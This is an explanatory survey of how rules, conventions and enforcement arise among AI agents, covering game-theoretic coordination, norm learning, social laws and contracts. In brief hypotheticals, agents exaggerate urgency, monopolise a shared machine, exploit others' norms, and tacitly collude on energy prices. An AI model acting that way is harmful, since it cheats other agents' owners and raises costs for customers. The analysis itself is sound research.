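# Emergent rules and machine-enforced protocols among AI agents

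## Rules, norms and enforcement among artificial agents

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In older agents, programmers wrote out the goals, beliefs and plans explicitly. Many newer agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. Most of their behaviour comes from what the model learned from that text, together with the instructions, memory and software tools that people add. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) call the knowledge inside such a model "a big black box". Its contents are hard to inspect, so reading the program is a poor way to predict what the agent will do.

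When several agents work in the same place, each needs some idea of what the others will do. That may come from habits they develop together, rules that somebody has designed, or software that makes certain actions impossible. Research on the subject comes from game theory, economics, law and computer science, and much of it predates language models.

When agents working for different owners need a computer that only one of them can use at a time, they have to settle who goes first. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory version of this situation with five coding agents. Each agent has its own task of reconstructing a program from its executable and documentation, and can't make progress without using the shared machine. In the basic set-up, each has 25 minutes for the task and 1,000 credits to bid with. Before each turn, the agents declare which place in the queue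 they want, for how long, and what they will pay. They can then send one another private messages before voting on the order, and a scheduler allocates time based on the votes. The bids are public, but the agents are instructed not to disclose how many credits or how much time they have left.

Kumar and colleagues told the agents to rely mainly on the bids and left them to find their own rules for the rest. In one exchange, an agent proposed ranking by task number, lowest first, because every other agent could apply the same rule without consulting anyone. Another agent later cited this as the group's "established tie-break".

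A single owner could have settled the matter by giving all five agents the same instructions, but separate owners can each train and instruct only their own agent. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) argue in *Guardrails Between Agents* that no owner can rely on the precautions the others have taken. Better-behaved agents would not remove the difficulty, because an agent that serves its owner perfectly will still meet agents that serve other owners.

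### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

Rules help with two different kinds of problem. In a coordination problem, any shared rule will do, such as all drivers keeping right or all keeping left. In the simplest version, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) applies to driving, two players choose between A and B, and each receives a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Once both keep right, neither gains by switching alone. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium, and this game has one for each side of the road.

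Agents often agree that some rule is better than none but disagree about which. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) is a telephone call that breaks off. If both people ring back, both hear a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens, so either way each gets 0. If one rings and the other waits, the one who rings pays for the call and gets 1, while the other gets 2. The tie-break by task number is somewhat similar, since everyone benefits from it but the agent with the highest number goes last in every tie.

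In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, and all are worse off if nobody cooperates. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police question two prisoners separately, and each must either stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, or confess, which counts as defecting. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, give it these payoffs, with A's payoff first in each cell:

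| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting is therefore better for A by 1 whatever B does. The game is symmetric, so both defect and get −2 each. Both would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them −1 each, but it is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting alone.

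The queue for the shared machine can also create this kind of dilemma. Agents cannot see how much time the others have left, so each can move up the queue by exaggerating its urgency. If they all do this, the claims carry no information, and an agent that really is about to run out of time cannot show it.

Announcing a rule is nearly enough to get drivers to keep right, since a driver who believes that the others will obey has every reason to obey too. But an announcement alone does not get the two prisoners to cooperate, because a prisoner who believes the other's promise still does better by breaking its own.

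### Conventions, norms and institutions

A convention is a regularity that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it, even if they never agreed to it aloud. David Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke. The philosopher David Lewis defined the idea precisely in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his definition. Under his definition, everyone conforms to the regularity and expects everyone else to conform. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and each wants everyone to conform provided that all but one already do. Some other regularity could have done the same job, which makes the convention arbitrary. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

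A norm is a shared standard of behaviour whose breach others disapprove of or punish. Conventions can turn into norms. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) gives the example of pedestrians who keep to the right to avoid bumping into each other. If some of them still keep right on an empty street at night, the convention has become a norm, and they now think of keeping right as the proper way to walk. Lewis expected conventions in general to become norms, because someone who departs from a convention acts against their own preferences as well as everyone else's, and so invites reproach. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a group could follow a convention without ever enforcing it or regarding it as a norm.

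Norms matter most in social dilemmas, where a convention alone gives no reason to cooperate. If defecting against a cooperating partner in the table above brings disapproval that lowers the defector's payoff by 2, that payoff falls from 0 to −2. This is worse than the −1 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since cooperating with a defector still yields −3. The norm has turned the dilemma into something closer to a coordination problem, in which each agent does well to cooperate if it expects the other to. This works only if disapproval makes the agent worse off, and it is far from obvious whether that is true of an artificial agent.

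The economic historian Douglass North used the word "institution" for the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another. In *Institutions*, North (1991) included both informal constraints, such as taboos, customs and codes of conduct, and formal ones, such as constitutions, laws and property rights. He held that people had devised them to "create order and reduce uncertainty in exchange". Among artificial agents, an institution is a rule or commitment that outlasts the occasion on which it arose and shapes later behaviour. Kumar and colleagues, who follow North, reserve "emergent institution" for rules that the agents devise themselves. The tie-break by task number qualifies as an emergent institution once agents keep citing it in later rounds.

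North also described when people can cooperate without elaborate formal institutions. Players usually benefit from cooperating when they meet repeatedly, know each other's past behavior, and are few in number. Cooperation is hard to sustain when the game happens once or has a known end, when the players know little about each other, or when there are many of them. Village trade meets the conditions for easy cooperation, but long-distance trade doesn't, so merchants who engaged in it came to need standard weights, notaries and courts. Five agents that share a machine for an afternoon resemble village traders much more than do the thousands of unacquainted agents that might meet in an online market.

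A hierarchy is a stable ranking in which some agents regularly yield to others or take orders from them. It would settle who calls back when a telephone call is cut off, since the junior party would always do so. Agents that accept a ranking avoid bargaining, but the same ones give way every time.

### Designing rules and making them bind

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players reach a desired outcome. For example, if agents bid for machine time, an agent that has to pay to go first has a reason to wait if it can. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the design of rules for artificial agents to the "social laws" that Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 1995. These are constraints that a designer imposes to rule out bad equilibria while leaving each agent otherwise free. The field has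 since been divided between people who write rules from the top down and people who study how norms spread among the agents themselves.

Promises and threats must also be credible. An agent might threaten to leave the machine idle unless it goes first, but once it has come second, carrying out the threat would only waste its own turn. To exclude such empty threats, Christoffersen and colleagues use subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of equilibrium in which no agent can gain by deviating alone at any point in the game, not just at the start.

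A commitment device is anything that lets an agent bind its future actions in a way that others can rely on. North gives a political example. A capital market will not develop where a ruler can seize people's assets at will, and rulers who promised restraint seldom kept it up for long because wars kept emptying their treasuries. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Parliament stood above the crown, and the security of property became credible because the king could no longer take it arbitrarily.

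A binding rule needs enforcement, which takes two basic forms. Prevention, called regimentation in the older literature on agents, makes the forbidden action impossible. In Mellema and colleagues' example, a school that wants no parking at its gate can put up a barrier. Deterrence leaves the action possible but punishes it afterwards, so that the expected penalty exceeds the gain. The school could instead fine drivers who park there.

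Software is well suited to preventing breaches of rules, and the idea of using it to enforce agreements took shape in the 1990s. *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1994) defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". Such contracts were meant to reduce cheating, accidents and the need for trusted middlemen. In one of Szabo's examples, if someone who has bought a car on credit stops paying, the contract automatically returns control of the keys to the bank. This might be cheaper and more effective than sending a person to repossess the car. Szabo recognized that the contract would need exceptions, such as not disabling the car while it is traveling at 75 mph on a freeway.

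Szabo's *Smart Contracts* (1996), a fuller essay under the same title, named the vending machine as the primitive ancestor of smart contracts. The machine takes coins and hands over the goods, and breaking into it costs more than the money inside is worth. Szabo distinguished reactive security, such as a court that acts after a breach, from proactive security, such as a combination lock. This distinction is close to the one between deterrence and prevention, except that Szabo required only that a breach be expensive, not impossible. Today "smart contract" usually means a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules.

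The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote about code out of concern about power. *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998) lists four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, the market, and architecture, meaning the physical make-up of the world. On the internet, code takes the place of architecture. People can choose to break a law and risk a penalty afterwards, but code is "not optional" for anyone but a hacker. Lessig compared the university networks at Chicago and Harvard. At Chicago, anyone could plug in a machine and go online anonymously, because the provost wanted the network to protect speech as strongly as the First Amendment does. At Harvard, only registered machines could connect, and the university could trace what each of them did. Both networks used the same underlying internet protocols, and the difference came from an administrator's decision.

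Lessig drew the political conclusion in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000) that people decide what code permits, because they write it. He argued that if the public takes no part in that decision, programmers and private interests will make it. Lessig was asking who gets to write the rule, whereas Szabo had mostly asked what automatic enforcement could save the parties to a contract.

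### Three views and six questions

There are broadly three views on whether agents that want a predictable future would build rules of their own, and whether anyone should want a machine to enforce those rules.

- **Rules emerge.** Agents that deal with each other repeatedly will work out conventions, norms and rankings for themselves, with nobody in charge.
- **Rules need design.** Agents will break a rule whenever breaking it pays, so somebody has to design the rules and make them binding.
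- **Binding rules misfire.** Every agreement leaves some situations out (economists speak of incomplete contracts), and a machine that enforces it to the letter will do the wrong thing in cases nobody foresaw.

A person can hold more than one of these views, for example by trusting emergent rules in coordination problems and designed rules in social dilemmas. The views differ on six questions, and experiments can at least partly answer most of them.

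1. Do agents form stable rules when nothing enforces them? The view that rules emerge needs this to happen in social dilemmas too, where breaking the rule pays.
2. Do stable hierarchies form among agents? A ranking is a cheap source of predictability if those at the bottom put up with it.
3. Which binding mechanisms make agents cooperate? A proof about perfectly calculating players may not carry over to agents that run on language models.
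4. Is it better to block forbidden actions or to punish them? Blocking is more certain, but it also stops an agent from breaking a rule on the rare occasion when it should.
5. Who keeps the enforcer honest? The host, meaning the party that runs the platform and applies its rules, may have an agent of its own in the queue.
6. Can anyone change an enforced rule that turns out wrong? Agents can't plan around a rule that changes too easily, and if nobody can change it they have to live with its mistakes.

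## The view that agents who want predictability will create rules themselves

The case for emergent rules begins with a single agent that is unsure of its own judgement. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner argued that such an agent often does better to give up some of its options. On this account, people are predictable because they can't work out the best action in every situation, so they fall back on rules of thumb. A perfectly informed agent would be hard to predict because it would adjust to every small change around it.

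### When fewer options are better

Heiner's argument takes one action at a time and asks whether the agent should have it available at all. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the test with five quantities:

- π is the probability that the situation calls for the action.
- r is the probability that the agent takes the action when the situation calls for it.
- w is the probability that the agent takes the action when the situation does not call for it.
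- g is the gain from taking the action at the right time.
- l is the loss from taking it at the wrong time.

Having the action available brings an expected gain of πrg and an expected loss of (1−π)wl. The agent should keep the action if the gain is larger, and rearranging that inequality gives Heiner's reliability condition:

r/w > [(1−π)/π] × (l/g)

The left side measures how well the agent can tell right times from wrong ones. Heiner called the right side the tolerance limit.

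Suppose an agent normally runs its job on a shared machine at noon, but could run it early whenever it expects a midday rush. Rushes come on 10% of days (π = 0.1). The agent foresees 80% of them (r = 0.8), but it also moves the job needlessly on 30% of ordinary days (w = 0.3). Moving the job gains it 5 credits on a rush day and costs it 2 on any other day. The agent's reliability ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which is below the tolerance limit of 9 × 2/5, or 3.6, so it should run the job at noon every day. Trying to foresee rushes would bring an expected gain of 0.40 credits a day and an expected loss of 0.54.

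If the agent could cut its false alarms to 20% of ordinary days, its ratio would rise to 4 and the option would be worth having. If rushes came on only 5% of days, the limit would rise to 7.6. The first actions an agent gives up are thus those that suit rare situations, even though they would sometimes help.

Better information may not be enough to bring the option back. Araki (1990), in *Reliability of Decision Making*, restates Heiner's condition as a theorem and separates the reliability of a message from the agent's skill in using it. Suppose a forecaster issues a warning on 90% of rush days and 10% of other days, a ratio of 9. The agent moves its job on 80% of the days with a warning and 20% of the days without one, a ratio of 4. Both ratios are above the limit of 3.6. But overall, the agent moves its job on 74% of rush days and 26% of other days, a ratio of about 2.8, so it should still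 stay at noon.

Heiner held that agents become less reliable as their surroundings become more volatile, which leaves them fewer actions worth keeping. Langlois draws the odd conclusion that behaviour should be predictable in both very stable and very volatile surroundings. In very stable surroundings, an agent repeats the one action that always works. When conditions begin to change, it gains by varying its response, and when they change too fast for it to keep up, it returns to a fixed routine.

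Langlois uses a game to show that the routine at the volatile end is of a different kind. Two players choose among three actions and get 3 each if they match, 0 if they don't. One player also has a fourth action that gives it 2 whatever the other does. If that player can match the other with probability p, trying to match is worth 3p on average, so the fourth action is better whenever p is below two-thirds. A player that always takes the fourth action is perfectly predictable, but only because it no longer tries to coordinate.

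Heiner's reliability condition explains why an uncertain agent would have routines, but explaining shared rules takes a further step. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) takes that step for artificial agents. It argues that participants do better when behaviour stays mutual and predictable, and that their interactions become institutionalised as a result. This seems right when the routines fit together, but the reliability condition doesn't ensure that they do. If every agent sharing a machine runs its job at noon, each is easy to predict, but there is a rush every day.

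### How a convention takes hold

Theories of convention try to explain how routines come to fit together. In the game with three matching actions, two players may choose the same action by chance. If they then repeat it, neither has a reason to switch. A ranking could start in the same way, if two agents both come to expect that the same one of them will give way.

Langlois measures the gain in predictability with entropy, −Σ f log f, where f is the frequency of each possible outcome. The game has nine outcomes, one for each pair of actions. If all nine are equally common, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If the players always land on the same outcome, it is zero. A convention also spares each player the work of adapting. A player whose partner switches at random between two actions has to switch just as often to keep matching, but can stop once the partner settles on one. Entropy doesn't measure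 payoffs, so two players that always choose the same mismatched pair of actions also have an entropy of zero, even though they earn nothing.

Lewis's definition doesn't determine which of several possible conventions a group will adopt. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both follow convention A, 2 each if both follow convention B, and 0 if they differ. If a share x of the others use A, then using A is worth 3x on average and using B is worth 2(1−x). A is better when 3x > 2 − 2x, so when x > 0.4. If everyone uses B, the group will stay with B, because an agent that switched to A alone would get nothing. But if the share using A rises above 40%, everyone else has a reason to switch too.

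In 1993, the economist Peyton Young worked out how random errors affect this situation. In his model, agents look at a sample of recent choices and usually choose the best response to it, but occasionally choose at random. A simplified version with nine agents shows the effect. In each round, every agent has a 90% chance of choosing the better response to the previous round's tally and a 10% chance of choosing the other convention.

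If the group is using B, four slips in the same round will move it to A, because four out of nine is 44%. If it is using A, moving it back takes six slips, because with five the share of A-users is still 44%. Four or more slips happen about once in 120 rounds, and six or more about once in 15,600, so over the long run the group follows A about 99% of the time. Rarer slips favour A more strongly, but they also make the group wait longer for the change. With a slip probability of 1%, a group that starts with B stays there for more than 800,000 rounds on average. Whether the long run matters in practice depends on how often agents err and how fast they play.

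Random errors favour the convention that takes more slips to upset, which may not be the one with the highest payoff. Suppose B is now a safe choice that gives an agent 2 whatever the others do, like the fourth action in Langlois's game. A still gives 3 if the other agent also uses it and 0 otherwise, so using A is better only when more than two-thirds of the others use it. Four slips out of nine are enough to move the group from A to B, but seven are needed to move it back. Over time the group will mostly follow B, although every agent would be better off if all followed A. A rule can therefore be stable and easy to predict but worse for everyone than another rule they could have had.

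Lewis's and Young's agents have some idea of what the others are doing. In 1997 Shoham and Tennenholtz, who had earlier proposed designed "social laws", asked how little an agent needs to know. They studied a learning rule called highest cumulative reward, in which an agent adds up the rewards it has received from each action in recent encounters and chooses the action with the larger total. The agent does not need to know what the others receive or believe. They proved that in a certain class of games, agents that meet at random and follow this rule eventually reach a convention acceptable to all of them. They also derived a limit on how quickly this can happen, and used simulations to examine how memory and the frequency of updating affect the speed.

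### Expectations among strangers

In these models everyone knows from the start what the possible actions are and what each one yields. Sociologists have considered a more basic situation, in which two strangers meet with nothing in common and what each should do depends on what the other expects. Talcott Parsons called this double contingency and thought that the two could solve it only by drawing on a culture they already shared. Niklas Luhmann thought that order could develop from the encounter itself. One person makes a tentative move, such as a glance or a gesture, the other responds, and after a while they can base their expectations on their history together.

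Dittrich, Kron and Banzhaf (2003) simulated Luhmann's idea in *On the Scalability of Social Order*. Two agents take turns to display a number. Each remembers how it has responded to the other's numbers and how the other has responded to its own. When choosing a number, an agent may want to do what the other expects of it, to make the other's reaction as predictable as possible, or both. One parameter sets the weight of each motive, and another sets how much chance affects the choice.

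With two agents, order appeared under a wide range of settings. In one run with 64 possible numbers, in which the agents aimed only to meet expectations, they settled after about 400 steps into a pattern in which each used four numbers. At step 1,950, one agent displayed a completely unusual number. The other could no longer tell what was expected of it and replied more or less at random, which confused the first agent in turn. They took about 250 steps to settle into a new pattern.

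Order usually disappeared when Dittrich and colleagues moved from two agents to many. Each agent had been using its own past behaviour to guess what its partner expected, but that behaviour is a poor guide to what a new partner expects. The researchers then had agents base their guesses on how others had behaved towards them. Groups then developed shared patterns, but only if they had fewer than about ten agents. When three randomly chosen agents also watched each exchange and learned from it, order appeared however many agents there were.

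Even with observers, this worked only when agents cared solely about meeting others' expectations. If they gave half or all of the weight to making reactions predictable, order broke down as the group grew. That counts against the simplest form of the view that rules emerge, since agents in a large group got a predictable future by trying to do what was expected of them rather than by seeking predictability. A plausible explanation is that agents have had different encounters and so find different reactions predictable, which means their separate searches for certainty do not lead them to the same behavior.

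The simulation's agents can't recognise one another, and Dittrich and colleagues did not include trust or social networks, either of which might help. The simulation also has no payoffs, so no agent gains by disappointing another. In a social dilemma, agents would find it much harder to keep meeting each other's expectations.

### Agents that minimise surprise

Some later theories make predictability the agent's whole objective. They define the surprise of an event as −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave it. The average surprise at which side of the road the next driver takes is 1 bit if half of drivers keep right, but about 0.08 bits if 99% do. An agent that wants to reduce its average surprise therefore has a reason to want a rule of the road. In 2021 Mattis Hartwig and Achim Peters extended this principle to several agents. They argued that it can explain why agents cooperate,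 agree on social rules or do neither, depending on the circumstances.

Making rules is only one way for an agent to avoid surprise. It could also shut itself in a dark room where nothing happens, or stop other agents from doing anything unexpected, for instance by booking the shared machine around the clock so that their requests never disturb its plans.

Defenders of the theory reply that a living creature expects to be fed and warm, so it would find starving in a dark room extremely surprising. An artificial agent could likewise expect to finish its task. This answers the dark room objection by writing the agent's goals into its expectations, so the agent's behavior then depends on those goals at least as much as on any general preference for predictability. The reply is weaker against the agent that books up the machine, because that agent finishes its own task and is never surprised.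 To rule out that behavior, the agent would also have to expect the others to get their turns.

A further difficulty is that an agent may want others to be predictable without wanting to be predictable itself. The standard illustration is the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the player who wants a mismatch shows heads 60% of the time, the opponent can always show heads and gain an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points a round. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. Hunted animals face a similar problem. Many zigzag erratically when the predator is close, although they may run straight when it is far away.

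The queue for a shared machine has elements of both kinds of game. All the agents benefit from knowing the order of turns, and none loses by revealing that it will follow the agreed tie-break. In bidding, however, an agent that knows exactly how much a rival can pay need only bid slightly more, so each would like to see the others' balances while hiding its own. Agents left to themselves would probably develop rules about turns and ties fairly easily, but would be much slower to develop rules that require them to show their balances. Such rules ask each agent to give up some secrecy so that the others will too, and an agent that can cheat unnoticed has a strong incentive to do so.

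### Why pointless rules can help

When agents can gain by breaking a rule, other agents have to punish those who break it. A newcomer can't tell from a rule's wording whether the group still enforces it, and if serious violations are rare, it may take a long time to find out. Rules that serve no practical purpose may help newcomers find out. Human societies have many of these, such as rules about what colour to wear to a funeral or which hand to use for a given task.

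Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield called these "silly rules" in a 2019 paper and studied them in a simulation. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) summarises that work. When something shook members' belief that their group could enforce its important rules, groups with enough silly rules were better at keeping their members, as long as the silly rules were easy to follow. The extra rules gave everyone more chances to see whether enforcement was working.

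Suppose a newcomer thinks a group is equally likely to enforce its rules or not. Groups that enforce their rules punish 80% of violations, and other groups punish 20%. If the first two violations the newcomer sees are both punished, the newcomer should be about 94% sure that the group enforces its rules. If the group has one important rule and somebody breaks it once a week, seeing two violations takes two weeks. If it also has nine silly rules, each broken just as often, it takes about a day and a half. The newcomer can apply this conclusion to important rules only if groups that punish silly violations also punish serious ones.

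Köster and colleagues tested a related idea with agents that learned by trial and error. The agents were small neural networks that started with no knowledge of rules, language or how to move. They moved around a grid and collected berries of 24 colours, each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry became worth only 1 point to it. The delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry had harmed it.

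The agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the target. One version of the game had no rules. In another, eating the poisonous berry marked the eater with a colour that only the others could see, and an agent that hit a marked target received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A third version added a silly rule, under which eating a particular harmless berry also marked the eater.

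A taboo on the poisonous berry helped the agents, because punishment came sooner than the poison's effects and was easier to connect with the berry. When the silly rule was added, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues explain that the silly rule gave agents more practice at punishing. An agent has to learn to spot a marked target, aim and fire, and this skill is the same whichever rule the target broke. If untrained agents ate berries of all colours equally, the silly rule would double the number of violations they could practise on.

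This experiment only partly supports the view that rules emerge, because the agents did not invent either taboo. The game specified which berries were forbidden, marked every offender without error, and rewarded each correct punishment. The agents had to learn to enforce and obey rules that already existed. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared what the law was and private people enforced it.

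### Learning the rules of a group

People often learn what a group forbids much faster than they could by trial and error. They see someone pass up an obvious benefit and guess that a rule forbids taking it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason this way. Each agent assumes that the others follow a shared set of norms, but doesn't know which norms. It starts with a probability for each possible norm and revises those probabilities as it sees what the others do.

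The agents collect apples beside a river. The apples grow back more slowly as the river becomes polluted, so someone has to clean it. Possible norms include not taking apples from another agent's territory, cleaning the river when more than 30% of it is dirty, and paying the agent that cleans it. In the underlying theory, an agent multiplies the penalty it attaches to breaking a norm by the probability that the norm exists, then subtracts the result from the action's reward. If it is 70% sure that an apple is off limits and the penalty is 2, it subtracts 1.4. It would therefore leave an apple worth 1 and take one worth 2.

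Oldenburg and Tan found that newcomers could learn an existing group's norms with far less experience than agents need when they learn only from punishment. The norms also survived as experienced agents "died" and new ones replaced them. Groups whose members started with different beliefs could settle on shared norms with nobody in charge. This happened partly because agents tried out norms they were unsure of, and the others took this as evidence that the norms existed.

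They could do so because they assumed there were shared norms to find, and they disliked breaking them. Oldenburg and Tan note that a norm is certain to be stable if agents believe in it strongly enough and are averse enough to breaking it. But that aversion comes from the agent's own motivation, which its designer chose. Among agents from separate owners, one without this aversion could learn the norms just as quickly, use them to predict the other agents, and take the apples those agents left behind.

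### Who benefits from an emergent rule

Agents can also develop a rule that works well for the group as a whole but leaves some of those it affects worse off. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) simulated agents that decide whether to let their owners' phones ring. The caller wants an answer, but the owner may not want to talk, and people nearby may not want the noise. Some agents followed a fixed list of norms. Others evolved their own by combining and altering rules that had worked and dropping those that hadn't. A third group also explained their decisions by citing the norms behind them, and the agents of people nearby could accept the explanation or punish the decision.

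In a society where agents gave everyone's interests equal weight, those affected judged that 27% of the fixed agents' actions complied with the norms, compared with 56% for agents that evolved norms and 89% for agents that also gave explanations. The average payoff across the three groups rose from 0.68 to 1.21 to 1.94. The agents that evolved norms without giving explanations arrived at cautious ones, such as letting urgent calls ring, while those that gave explanations ended up with the single norm of always letting the phone ring.

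That norm is completely predictable and suits callers very well. The phone's owner does worse in some cases, losing 1.5 points by answering a casual call from a stranger and gaining 1.5 by ignoring it. The scoring also strongly favors explanations. When a phone rings in a library, a person nearby normally loses 1 point, but gains 1 point if their agent accepts the explanation. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the assumption that people benefit from a nuisance when there is a good reason for it.

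The score included callers, owners and bystanders, but agents may also form rules at the expense of people whose interests play no part in their learning. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes two such cases, tacit collusion in an energy market and "implicit social scoring" in social welfare, among the patterns that could emerge from interacting AI systems. Trading agents that keep prices high without agreeing to do so can predict one another well, but their customers pay more for electricity.

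## The view that rules must be designed and made binding

The case for designed rules starts from the simplest Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents meet once, neither has a reason to keep a promise, and both defect. Each can predict the other's choice, but that doesn't help either of them.

Repeated dealings can change this, because an agent that defects may face retaliation later. But if both agents know that they will play exactly ten rounds, both defect in the tenth, since no retaliation can follow. Nothing they do in the ninth can alter that, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Retaliation also requires an agent to recognise whoever cheated it, which is difficult where anyone can open a new account. People who think that rules must be designed conclude that in such cases something outside the agents has to hold them to their promises.

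### Laws laid down in advance

The simplest approach is to set the rules before the agents start. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a planned building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single person could be expected to write all the programs, let alone rewrite them whenever a robot joined or left. But if the robots resolved every encounter as it happened, they might have to negotiate at every step. A rule that robots keep to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without negotiation.

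In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, a social law is a set of constraints, each of which names an action and the conditions under which it is forbidden. The designer also chooses "focal states", the situations an agent may need to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is guaranteed to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law. Each added constraint makes other agents easier to plan around, but it also removes an action that the agent might have needed. For example, a ban on all movement would prevent robots from colliding, but it would also prevent them from reaching their destinations.

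They worked out traffic laws for robots on a square grid. The first law sends all the robots along one winding route that visits every square and returns to its start. The robots all move one step at a time, so the gaps between them never change and they can't collide. But on a grid of 100 by 100, a robot that wants to reach the square just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps.

The second law is for robots that can detect their immediate neighbours. It lays one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first, and sets rules for entering and leaving the blocks between streets. On an n by n grid with few robots for its size, a journey that would take a robot t steps alone takes about t + 2n steps. A 100-step journey on the 100 by 100 grid would take about 300 steps.

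Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote these laws by hand. They proved that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Finding one is hard because constraints interact. One action may work only if the law forbids a second action that some other plan needs, so the designer may have to search a huge number of combinations. The problem becomes manageable if an agent's state divides into a small number of parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. The designer also needs to solve it only once, as long as the agents stay the same.

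Finding a law that prevents undesirable outcomes with as few restrictions as possible is also hard. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) proves that this problem is NP-hard even if the agents act only once. The paper calls a law useful if the undesirable outcomes never occur when every agent obeys it, and minimal if removing any restriction would make it no longer useful.

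In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a law forbids both agents to defect, each gets −1. If the only outcome to avoid is mutual defection, forbidding just A to defect is enough. That law is useful and minimal, but B can still defect and will, which leaves A with −3. A designer who wants to restrict agents as little as possible must still decide which of them to restrict.

All of this assumes that agents obey social laws. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that agents in this theory do so only because their designers built them to. Tennenholtz (1998) similarly said of his own earlier work that some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. Laws fixed in advance thus work well for coordination problems, where agents gain by obeying, but in a social dilemma agents need another reason to obey.

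### Contracts that change the payoffs

A formal contract is an agreed transfer of payoff that depends on what the agents do and happens automatically. It leaves each agent free to defect but makes defecting unattractive. Christoffersen and colleagues give the example of a contract under which any agent that defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes:

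| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Each agent now does better by 0.5 if it cooperates, whatever the other does. Any fine above 1 would work, because an agent gains 1 by defecting in the original game. Both agents have a reason to sign, because they get −1 each if both do. If either refuses, they play the original game and get −2 each.

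Two simpler arrangements don't achieve this. Agents could reward each other with voluntary gifts, but an agent that has already benefited from another's cooperation has no reason to give anything in return. Agents could also bind themselves to particular actions, but they will only do so if the action leaves them better off. Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate this with Cleanup, which resembles Oldenburg and Tan's game of apples beside a river that somebody has to clean. A selfish agent wouldn't commit to cleaning while the others eat, but it might agree to be paid for each piece of waste it removes.

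Their main theorem covers games with many steps as well as single choices. One agent proposes a contract at the start, and it takes effect only if all the others accept it. If the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the agents' total payoff.

The first step of the proof is to find the most the proposer can get. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest total payoff is −2. The other agent can get −2 by rejecting the contract, so it won't accept less, which leaves the proposer at most 0. In general, if W* is the highest total payoff and V_j is what agent j would get without a contract, the proposer can get at most W* minus the sum of V_j over all the other agents.

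The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that fines any departure from the jointly optimal plan so heavily that nobody departs from it, and charges each other agent a signing fee equal to its entire gain from the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the fee is 1. Both agents then cooperate, the proposer gets −1 + 1 = 0, and the other agent gets −1 − 1 = −2. If a contract led to a lower total, the proposer couldn't get as much without leaving another agent worse off than if it had rejected the contract.

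With a fee of 1, the other agent gets −2 whether or not it accepts the contract, so it might reject it. But it would accept any fee below 1. If it rejected a fee of exactly 1, the proposer could always do better by raising the fee from 0.99 to 0.999 and so on, and would never have a best choice. In an equilibrium every agent makes a best choice, so the other agent must accept the fee of 1.

Under the theorem, the agents therefore reach the largest total, but the proposer keeps the whole gain. A selfish proposer would not offer the even split in the table above. Christoffersen and colleagues think this doesn't matter for, say, a fleet of robots that has to coordinate, but they call it clearly unfair in other settings. A designer can limit the size of transfers, though this may lower the total. The theorem fails if several agents can make proposals, an arrangement that might seem fairer. An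 agent may use an early contract to steer the game towards a situation where it would do well by rejecting the next agent's proposal, and so can demand more for accepting it.

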